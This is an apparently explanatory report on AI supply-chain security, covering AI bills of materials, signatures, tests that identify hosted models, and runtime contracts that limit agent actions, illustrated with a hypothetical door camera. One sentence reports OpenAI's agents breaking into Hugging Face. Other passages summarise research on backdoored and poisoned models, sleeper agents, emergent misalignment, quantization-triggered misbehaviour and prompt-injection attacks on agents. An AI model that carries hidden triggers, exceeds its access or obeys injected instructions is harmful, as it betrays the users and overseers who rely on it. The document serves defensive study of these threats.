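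Hosted models also pose a difficulty because they are updated frequently, a problem CISA discusses for cloud software in general. CISA normally expects a new SBOM with every new version, but cloud services change so often that this could overwhelm both provider and customer. It mentions the option of capturing snapshots and delivering them through a programming interface, which a customer's software could query automatically. If the hosted model mistakes the stranger for a courier on a Tuesday night, the manufacturer would need the snapshot for that night.

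### Composer 2 and its missing lineage

In March 2026, Cursor, a US company that makes a popular AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 and promoted its results on coding tests without mentioning that the base model was Kimi K2.5. Financial Express reports that within hours, a developer called Fynn found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a response from Cursor's service.

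Cursor confirmed it. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also reports. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor had permission to use the model. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through a hosting company, Fireworks AI.

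So the problem was disclosure, and a single lineage entry would have fixed it. Without one, customers depended on a label that Cursor could easily have renamed. They couldn't examine the weights because they used Composer 2 over a network.

An incomplete inventory can be worse than none. CISA wants SBOMs to be thorough enough that if a component is not listed, customers can conclude that a newly reported vulnerability in it does not affect them. Suppose an inventory listed Composer 2 but not its base model, Kimi K2.5, and a researcher then found a serious flaw in Kimi. A customer who searched the inventory for Kimi would find nothing and wrongly conclude that they were safe.

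Buyers may also care about a model's lineage for political reasons. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report in which two US House committees disclosed that Cursor's maker had told them it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. A customer with a similar policy can't apply it without knowing where its models came from.

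It is less clear how much retraining ends the relationship, because the G7 list uses the phrase "largely derived" without setting a threshold. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's figure that 85 per cent of the computing budget went into additional training. Friedman and Leiserson agree that lineage is hard to document precisely after extensive retraining or when someone merges several models, but they consider it critical for tracing inherited characteristics. The share of computing power is a poor guide to those characteristics, so it is safer to record the base model regardless of how much training followed.

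### Formats and generators

CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used file formats for inventories. It cites the December 2025 edition of ECMA-424 for CycloneDX and ISO/IEC 5962:2021 for SPDX. CycloneDX added entries for models and datasets in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX added them in version 3.0 in 2024. The 2021 edition of SPDX therefore lacks them, so a buyer needs to know which version of a format its supplier used. This is easy to check because the G7 list includes the format's name and version among its metadata. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has also issued guidelines on inventories for AI, software and hardware.

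Several tools can generate an AI inventory automatically by gathering what a model's publisher has put online and arranging it in the format's fields. If the publisher wrote nothing about the model's limitations, the tool has nothing to enter.

### What 97,940 generated inventories contain

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much information such a tool can find. They collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They ran a free generator from the security organisation OWASP on each model. The generator produces an inventory in CycloneDX format and scores the inventory's completeness out of 100.

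The score has five categories. Each category earns its maximum points multiplied by the share of its fields that contain something:

$$S_i = \frac{F_{\text{present},i}}{F_{\text{total},i}} \times W_i$$

Here $W_i$ is the maximum for category $i$. The tool adds up the five results and then multiplies the sum by a penalty factor if important fields are missing. Two or three missing critical fields lower the score by 10 per cent, four or more lower it by 20 per cent, and five or more missing fields of the next rank lower it by a further 5 per cent.

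| Category | Maximum points | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.8% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% |

These averages add up to 57.0 points, but penalties lowered the mean score to 54.3. All models scored between 46.6 and 68.7.

The perfect result for required fields means little. They hold such things as the format's name and the inventory's serial number, which the generator can supply itself. Every model therefore starts with 20 points, whatever its publisher wrote. The results for individual fields are more useful:

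| Field | Share of inventories |
|---|---|
| Name, version, package identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, performance metric | 0% |

A filled-in field can be misleading. Almost every inventory had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained more than placeholder text.

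The zeros more likely mean that the generator failed to extract the information than that publishers left it out. Model cards exist partly to state a model's intended use, so it is hard to believe that not one publisher among almost 98,000 did so. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may influence which fields appear. The same problem could partly explain the low figures for limitations and safety, so those figures measure what reaches the inventory rather than what publishers have written.

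Most of the models generate text. The closest match to the door camera is the group of 3,090 models that take images and text and produce text. Adding up the study's figures for this group shows that 89 per cent had a licence entry, 33 per cent named a dataset, 20 per cent listed technical limitations and 21 per cent had a safety-risk assessment. A camera supplier choosing among these models could usually find out whether it may use a model, but could much less often find out where the model fails.

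Inventories that include one kind of documentation also tend to include others. Of those with both a research paper and a dataset, 49 per cent listed limitations, against 7 per cent of those with neither. The paper and dataset entries are quick to check, so a buyer could use them to narrow down a long list of candidates.

The score measures only whether a field contains something. A supplier that writes "none known" under limitations gets the same credit as one that lists fifty failures, and a false dataset entry raises the score as much as a true one. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 inventories by hand to check that they had recorded the scores correctly, but they did not test whether the entries were true.

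Many of the 269 models with the top score are redistributed or compressed versions of well-known models, like the file in the camera. A compressed copy can score well if its publisher carries over the original's documentation, even if nobody has tested the copy. The study's field results also include neither a hash nor a base model, the two entries that would help most to identify such copies.

The sample covers only Hugging Face models with some record of use. It doesn't cover private collections or models available only through a supplier's service, for which an outside tool would probably find even less.

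### Supply and demand

People who work on inventories generally welcomed the G7 list. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, argues that a map of an AI system's components speeds up the response to vulnerabilities. Dmitry Raidman, whose company Cybeats makes SBOM software, estimated that the list covers 80 to 90 per cent of what is needed, according to CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, but he thought it covered too little of what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber, who has also built a generator, worried that organisations might find the list hard to put into practice.

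Allan Friedman, the list's best-known critic, strongly supports the idea behind it. He led the US government's work on SBOMs for years and co-wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's memo. He told CyberScoop that the document lists kinds of data that could be useful, but "These aren't the minimum elements." In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, he said he liked much of the list but found many clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations.

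Friedman and Leiserson give security controls and input-output properties as examples. One company might list encryption as a security control and another might list staff training, and a program couldn't compare the two. They also object that the G7 experts developed the list without the broad public participation that produced the 2021 SBOM fields, so they doubt that it reflects what companies can supply.

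Their own proposal is meant to solve a timing problem. Suppliers have little reason to produce inventories that no customer requests, and customers struggle to request something that nobody has defined. A working group that only writes definitions could end up having no practical effect. If governments required inventories by a certain date without defining them, each supplier might produce something different.

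The memo therefore recommends that a group drawn from industry, government and civil society agree on a short list of fields while buyers require suppliers to track their components internally and answer questions about them. Its sample contract wording calls for an inventory good enough to assess promptly whether a newly discovered problem affects the product. Until suppliers have to share the inventory, though, buyers depend largely on their word that it exists.

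For the door camera, such a clause could be useful before anyone agrees on a format. PartCo would have to know that its model came from PictureWords and be able to tell the manufacturer when someone reports a fault in it. If PartCo didn't know the model's origin, the manufacturer would at least have grounds for a complaint.

The memo's draft list has nine fields for models, compared with 13 in the G7 list. The draft separates a model's supplier from the organisation that originally created it, which would solve the problem of naming a single producer for the camera's model. But it has no separate fields for capabilities or limitations, which it leaves to linked documents such as model cards. The memo also expresses doubt that intended uses are ready for a standard field, because people would first need a common vocabulary.

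This makes the shorter list easier to fill in consistently, but the list leaves out most of what the manufacturer wants to know about the model's behaviour. The trade-off seems reasonable for an inventory, because a reliable lineage entry lets the manufacturer find every affected camera after someone discovers a fault, whereas a free-text entry on limitations gives it no firm promise. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an inventory cannot fully capture how a system behaves at a particular moment.

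### Vulnerabilities and autonomy

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that an SBOM for AI is not enough to make the supply chain more secure. Organisations have to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The list includes an element that links to information on a model's known vulnerabilities, and its example is a static link to the provider's own security page. The manufacturer of the door camera would learn about the problem with orange jackets from that page only if PartCo knew about it and chose to publish it.

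The group also considered an element for how much an AI system decides by itself. It recognised that this would help in assessing the damage from a compromised system and was becoming more important as companies deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. But it left the element out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including safety requirements. The generator in the Hugging Face study has a field for autonomy, but it was empty in all 97,940 inventories.

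The omission matters for the door camera. Two products could use the same model, but one might only send alerts while the other can open the lock. Their entries in the Models cluster would be identical, including the hash. A careful author could record the connection to the lock under the system's data flow, which covers links to external services, but no entry specifically records whether the resident has to confirm before the door opens.

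## A tampered model: what hashes and tests can show

Suppose someone alters the door camera's model before the camera goes on sale, so that the model writes "courier" whenever a certain sticker is visible on a visitor's jacket. Its other descriptions stay the same. Security researchers call this a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger.

Whether the manufacturer can detect the change depends largely on when it was made. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three routes: poisoned training data, malicious fine-tuning of an existing model, and direct changes to the weights in storage or in transit. It adds that changing a few weights may have little noticeable effect up to a threshold, beyond which behaviour can change dramatically.

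### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check is to compare hashes. PartCo publishes the hash of its compressed file, and the manufacturer computes the hash of the file it received. If the two differ, the file has changed. But an attacker who can replace the file on PartCo's download page can probably replace the hash next to it as well.

A digital signature solves this problem. PartCo signs the hash with its private key, and the manufacturer verifies the signature with PartCo's public key. An attacker without the private key can change the file but can't produce a valid signature for the new version. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers also sign checkpoints, the intermediate copies they save during training, and verify each one before the next stage.

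A model usually comes as several files, because the settings that affect its output are stored separately from the weights. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so one signature covers the whole model.

Signatures are most useful when users can't rely on the website that stores the files. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone who had a publisher's signature for a model could still check whether the file had changed.

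A valid signature shows who issued the file. If the backdoor was already in the model when PartCo signed it, the manufacturer's check will succeed. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a similar case involving the software package of Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition models. Attackers exploited a vulnerability to publish malicious versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. A user who compared the download with the official listing would have found a match, because the malicious version was the official one. Developers discovered the attack when they noticed discrepancies in the package and mining activity in their own applications.

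ModelCo's signature doesn't help the manufacturer much either, because it covers PictureWords and not PartCo's altered file. PartCo has to sign the new file itself, and the manufacturer has to trust that PartCo verified the original before altering it.

### Signed training records

One way to rely less on that trust is to sign the steps that produced the model as well. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose an AI inventory made of signed, linked records. For the camera's model, it would work roughly like this:

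1. PartCo signs a record of each set of porch pictures, with its hash, source, licence and time of access.
2. It signs the training program, along with that program's SBOM.
3. After training, it signs the weights and links them to the data, the program and the settings.
4. It signs the finished system, which combines the weights with the program that runs them.

Changing any of these parts later causes a mismatch. PartCo can also use the links to find every model it trained with a library that turns out to be flawed.

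In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe a comparable scheme for research environments that handle sensitive data. It adds hashes of the model file and of each output to the CycloneDX format. In a camera, these hashes could tie an alert to the exact model that produced it, which would be useful evidence after a wrongful unlocking. They tested the scheme on a model that predicts cancer outcomes and reported 98.7 per cent "reproducibility fidelity". A faulty model could also score highly, because the figure concerns whether others can recreate the records and results.

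The benefit of these records depends on when the attacker acted:

| When the alteration happened | Signature on the final file | Signed training record |
|---|---|---|
| After PartCo signed the final file | Detects it | Detects it |
| After training, but before PartCo signed the final file | Misses it | Detects it if PartCo signed the weights as soon as training ended |
| In the porch pictures, before PartCo signed them | Misses it | Misses it |

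Safronov and colleagues present the detection of poisoned data as one of TAIBOM's uses, but the last row shows the limits of this use. A hash can reveal that a dataset has changed since someone signed it. If the poisoned pictures were already in the dataset at signing, the hash will still match and won't reveal them.

The paper states most of its assumptions. It explains that "trusted" does not mean "secure", and that the guarantees depend on honest dataset providers, reliable signing authorities and an uncompromised signing system. It leaves for future work how to withdraw a record after someone finds that a component was bad. For datasets too large to sign in full, it suggests signing hashes of a sample of the data. This would save a lot of work, but the sample might miss an attack that changed only a few files.

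PartCo also states that the weights were trained on the data. The signature proves that PartCo made this statement. To confirm that the statement is true, someone would have to repeat the training and obtain the same weights, which requires the data, the computing power and tight control over every source of randomness.

### Identifying a hosted model from its answers

In the hosted variant, the manufacturer has no file to hash and can only send inputs to PartCo's server and study the answers. Asking the model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5 per cent of the time. A supplier can also instruct a model to claim a different name.

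Statistical tests compare many answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a hosted service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Their measure of distance is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy, and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the service. The function $k$ counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of one). The distance is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

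With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the share of altered models it flags) of 77.4 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The alterations were compression and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in a model's text. The researchers also replaced one model with another in a harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens. This version detected every replacement except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent.

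Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed by more than a different model's answers would have. Compression or a mistake in the settings can also change the answers, so the differences don't prove dishonesty. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output.

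Cai and colleagues got worse results with the same test. On smaller models, it flagged compression less than 20 per cent of the time, often no more than chance. On larger models, its detection rate fell to about chance when a supplier used the compressed version for only a fifth of the answers. They also trained classifiers to tell compressed models' text from the originals', but these were right only about 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. The disagreement over small models matters for the camera because compression is one of the cheapest changes PartCo could make.

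### A cheaper test and its false alarms

Newer tests need much less text. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts, each a request to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to pick some options more often than others, even when asked to choose at random. The researchers sent each prompt 1,000 times to a trusted source and 50 times to the service under test. For each prompt, a chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value $p_j$, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sources ran the same model.

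They combine the five p-values like this, where $J$ is the number of prompts:

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

This formula gives most weight to the prompts that best distinguish the models. If four prompts give 0.5 and one gives 0.001, the combined value is about 0.005, well below the 0.05 limit for raising an alarm. An ordinary average would be about 0.4, too high to raise an alarm.

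The experiment covered 16 current models and all 240 ways of replacing one with another. For the four models that the researchers examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time. Auditing one of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. The 99.5 per cent is an average over 15 replacements and only one honest service. Wrongly flagging the honest service one time in 20 would lower the average by just 0.3 percentage points, so the figure is mainly evidence that the test detects replacements.

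False alarms became a serious problem when the supplier kept the model but changed its settings or instructions. Editing the instructions alone could make it look as though the supplier had replaced the model. With minor changes, such as a neutral instruction at the start, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of audits. With moderate changes, such as a request for answers in lowercase, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1 per cent.

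Another test was better at ignoring small changes in settings but missed more replacements. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how often its audit flagged different kinds of change:

| Change to the service | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature (the setting for randomness) | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 30% |
| No randomness at all | 60% |
| Different reasoning effort | 61% |
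| Different base model | 78% |

Researchers have also used such tests to check services that might not be supplying the models they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints, or access points for particular models, at three unofficial resellers, and eleven failed an identity test. On six endpoints the researchers built themselves, the same test wrongly flagged 3 per cent of cases with no replacement and missed 5 per cent of replacements, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain eleven failures. Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67 per cent of replacements on the same six endpoints.

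The most useful result for a manufacturer is that all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model's fingerprint but answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers used the real model and reduced its reasoning to save money. If so, the test identified the model correctly, but customers still got a much worse product than they had paid for.

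For the camera, the biggest obstacle is that all these tests need a trusted copy of the model. PorchWords Cloud runs only on PartCo's servers, so the manufacturer has nothing independent to compare it with. It could send the same porch pictures every week and compare the new descriptions with the old ones. This would reveal changes since the first week, but not a backdoor that was already there. A dishonest supplier could also learn to recognise the test pictures and use the approved model only for those.

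### Silent changes and hardware attestation

Repeated checks are worthwhile because hosted models do change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months. The checks used log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next words, which some services return with their text. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. One provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but would not share details.

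This method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but many services don't release the scores it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a version that needs only the model's text output, costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and worked on 131 endpoints. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a manufacturer to leave a hosted model unmonitored.

A cooperative supplier can offer stronger evidence, for example by agreeing on a random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, this makes the output nearly deterministic, so an auditor with a copy of the model can compare individual answers instead of relying on statistics over many.

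PartCo could also run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The processor can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program and weights it has loaded. PartCo could then give the manufacturer a hash of the hosted model to record in its inventory, along with evidence that the server was using that model.

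Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia chip with and without this protection. The protected version produced about 15 per cent less text per second when handling one request at a time, but the loss was under 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests. The main barrier is adoption, because suppliers must install suitable hardware and let others verify their software. The manufacturer also has to trust the chip maker. If PartCo loads the model with the backdoor, the hardware will correctly attest that it is running that model.

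### Backdoors that testing may never find

All the checks so far test whether the model is the right one. To find the backdoor itself, the manufacturer would have to examine the model's behaviour or its weights, and both approaches have theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about a malicious party that trains a model for someone else.

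The first result concerns a buyer who can only send inputs and read outputs. The malicious party can give this buyer a backdoored model, and no efficient test can find any input on which it differs from a clean model. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most internet security also relies on.

The second result applies to certain simple kinds of model. Even a buyer who can see all the weights and the training data has no efficient way to distinguish a model with a backdoor from a clean one. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems, including one related to modern cryptography, are hard to solve. The malicious party tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a signed training record could list genuine data and code and still describe a model with a backdoor.

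The second proof covers models far simpler than the one in the camera. Neither proof shows that every backdoor is undetectable, and a careless attacker may leave obvious traces. But the theorem does rule out a general test that would let PartCo certify any model as free of backdoors.

A small amount of poisoned training data can also create a backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Those documents made up roughly 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's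 training text.

The study is evidence against the natural assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. It also weakens the case for signing only a sample of a dataset, because a sample could easily miss 250 documents. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the study did not establish whether 250 documents would also be enough for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as misidentifying a visitor.

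Later training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models with backdoors and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. PartCo's fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor inherited from PictureWords, but PartCo can't count on this.

Detection is improving for models whose weights are available. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers, presents a scanner for language models. These models tend to memorise some of the poisoned examples in their training data, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of that data, then looks for fragments that cause unusual patterns inside the model. It works even when the trigger and the hidden behaviour are unknown, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models.

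The scanner needs the weights, so the manufacturer couldn't use it on the hosted variant. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it was developed for text, whereas the camera's trigger is a sticker in a picture. The manufacturer would have good reason to reject a model that the scanner flagged, but a negative result would be only weak evidence that the model is clean.

Developers who discover a problem of this kind also have few established ways to fix it. Nguyen and colleagues identified 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub and analysed a sample of 753 by hand. They found few fixes for problems in models and data, and those fixes were often indirect.

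### Tests that no longer apply

Even if nobody tampered with PictureWords and ModelCo tested it thoroughly, the manufacturer may not be able to rely on those test results for PartCo's fine-tuned version. There is good evidence that fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on very different ones.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the 1,000 training examples, their test detected the change more than half the time. A detection means the model's answers were different, though not necessarily worse.

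Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that models became more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets, though the effect was smaller than with deliberately harmful data. A supplier could therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident while improving its results on the supplier's own task.

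In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model responded about 20 per cent of the time with answers such as praise for enslaving humans, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone did not cause it.

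They also trained a version that behaved this way only when a trigger was present. Tests without the trigger would have missed the problem. PartCo's porch pictures are much less likely to have such effects than insecure code, but the experiment shows why testing only on porch pictures would be a mistake.

Compression usually does less damage to average scores. Cai and colleagues found that a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored almost the same as the original on most tests. With the 8-billion-parameter version, compression lowered the score on school maths problems from 65.4 to 61.6 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. The score on harder problems fell from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent, a drop larger than that variation. The smaller model's results are more relevant here because the camera's model has to fit on a cheap chip.

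Averages can also hide a deliberate change. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can behave normally at full precision and maliciously once someone compresses it. Such a model would have passed even honest, careful tests by ModelCo, because the harmful behaviour did not yet exist in the uncompressed file. The manufacturer therefore needs to test the final compressed file, preferably on the camera's own chip, and repeat the tests after every update.

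### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose the manufacturer does this. It takes 3,000 pictures of visitors who are not couriers, runs them through the finished camera, and never gets the word "courier". If the true failure rate is $p$ and the pictures are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

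$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 0.1 per cent, by a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A model with a failure rate above that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. If the manufacturer had seen one failure, the bound would rise to about 0.16 per cent.

Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent would produce many wrong descriptions across a widely used product. If a million cameras each describe 20 such visitors a day, they produce 20 million descriptions, and at the upper bound 20,000 of them would be wrong. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the manufacturer would need about 60 million tests without a failure.

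The calculation also assumes that the test pictures are representative of what the cameras will see. If only 150 of the 3,000 were taken at night, the bound for night-time pictures alone is about 2 per cent. If none showed an orange jacket, the test provides no separate bound for orange jackets. The result applies only to the version the manufacturer tested, so a silent update to a hosted model makes the result out of date.

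None of this helps against someone who chooses the input, because the bound describes the average failure rate over pictures drawn at random from ordinary use. Suppose the sticker that triggers the backdoor appears in one ordinary picture in a billion. The chance that it appears in any of the 3,000 tests is about three in a million, so the altered model will almost certainly pass. Its average failure rate in ordinary use may be well below 0.1 per cent, as the test suggests. But a burglar who knows about the sticker will wear it on every visit, and the model will fail on close to 100 per cent of those visits.

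## Contracts enforced while the model runs

A burglar can exploit a backdoored model only if the lock opens when the model writes "courier". Several proposals from 2026 intervene between a model's output and the action it triggers. They use a contract that limits the model's actions without specifying the model itself, and a separate program enforces it while the model runs. These systems check individual actions, whereas the smart-home framework mainly compared contracts with the network's policy when a device joined or changed.

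Most of the proposals concern agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions by making tool calls. A tool call is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as issue a refund. A manufacturer can treat the door camera's unlock request as a tool call.

The approach comes from design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer described for ordinary software in 1992. Such a contract states what must be true before a function runs, what will be true afterwards, and what stays true throughout. *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023) applied the idea to machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. It found that these libraries need contracts on the types of values that programs pass to them, and in some cases on the order of function calls. These contracts catch errors such as passing text where a function requires a number, but they do not check whether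 a trained model recognises couriers.

### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component guarantees certain behaviour provided its environment meets stated assumptions. Formally it is a triple $C = (V, A, G)$. $V$ is the set of variables that describe behaviour, $A$ the behaviours that meet the assumptions, and $G$ the behaviours that meet the guarantees. A component $M$ satisfies the contract if

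$$[\![M]\!] \subseteq G \cup \overline{A}$$

where $[\![M]\!]$ is everything the component can do and $\overline{A}$ is everything outside $A$. In other words, whenever the assumptions hold, the component keeps its guarantee. When they fail, it owes nothing.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply this to agents with a system called ContrAgent. Two of the three work at Sponsio Labs, and they developed ContrAgent from that company's software. Their variables are tests that ordinary code can run on a tool call, such as whether the agent is requesting a refund, how large the refund is, or how many it has already issued. A contract combines these tests with words about time, such as "always" and "until".

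In one example, the agent must obtain approval before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. Suppose it has the approval and proposes a refund of $50. The checker evaluates the call before the refund software runs and reaches one of three verdicts:

- *Fail*: the agent has broken a guarantee and nothing it does later can repair this.
- *Idle*: the environment has broken an assumption in the same irreparable way.
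- *Active*: neither has happened so far.

The $50 refund fails, so ContrAgent blocks it and sends the model a short explanation, which lets the model try something else. Some duties require a later action, such as sending a confirmation after each refund. These stay active until the session ends and fail if the agent hasn't carried them out by then.

For the camera, a similar rule would forbid unlocking before the resident confirms:

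$$(\neg\,\text{open}\;\;\mathsf{U}\;\;\text{confirm})\;\lor\;\Box\,\neg\,\text{open}$$

In this formula, $\neg$ means "not", $\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\Box$ means "always". It requires that the camera either sends no unlock request until a confirmation arrives or never sends one. This would be a poor rule for a door, because one confirmation in the morning would permit every later unlock request in the same session. ContrAgent can also measure the time since an event, so the manufacturer could require a confirmation within the 30 seconds before each request.

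### How ContrAgent performed

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on a public benchmark covering seven customer-service settings, including a bank and a library. In each setting, they gave 40 tasks to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written procedures permitted some of these tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
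| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

The prompt and the judge made the agent safer largely by stopping legitimate work too. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent because its verdict doesn't depend on the model. However, the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks (68 per cent).

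The contracts were less complete than they appear in the table. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75 per cent. The researchers attribute nearly all the misses to rules missing from the contracts, since the checker hardly ever misread an action. The checker also rarely blocked safe runs, and its false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent for 19 of the 23 models. The strongest models, such as GPT-5, seldom broke the procedures.

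Another test used attacks that hide instructions in emails or search results. In recorded runs of GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time without a defence and 11.1 per cent with ContrAgent. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6 to 71.8 per cent, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds. A version that learned its contracts from the attacks cut their success rate to 0.79 per cent, but Xiao and colleagues warn that they tested it on those same attacks, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against new ones.

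Across 22 models, 82 per cent of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. In the other 18 per cent, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves. A sign reading "courier with parcel" shown to the camera would fall into this second group, because it would produce an ordinary request to unlock for a visitor.

The choice of rules also strongly affects the score. In three settings of another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25 and 60 per cent of tasks on all four attempts, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. Nearly all its successful runs broke a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its rates of success with no rule broken were 59, 26 and 19 per cent in the three settings.

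### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

ContrAgent treats any permanent violation as a failure. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, allows for agents that sometimes deviate and then correct themselves. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the full definitions, some of which the first paper withheld because of a patent claim that has since been withdrawn. For the camera, a contract might look like this:

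| Part | What it states | Camera example |
|---|---|---|
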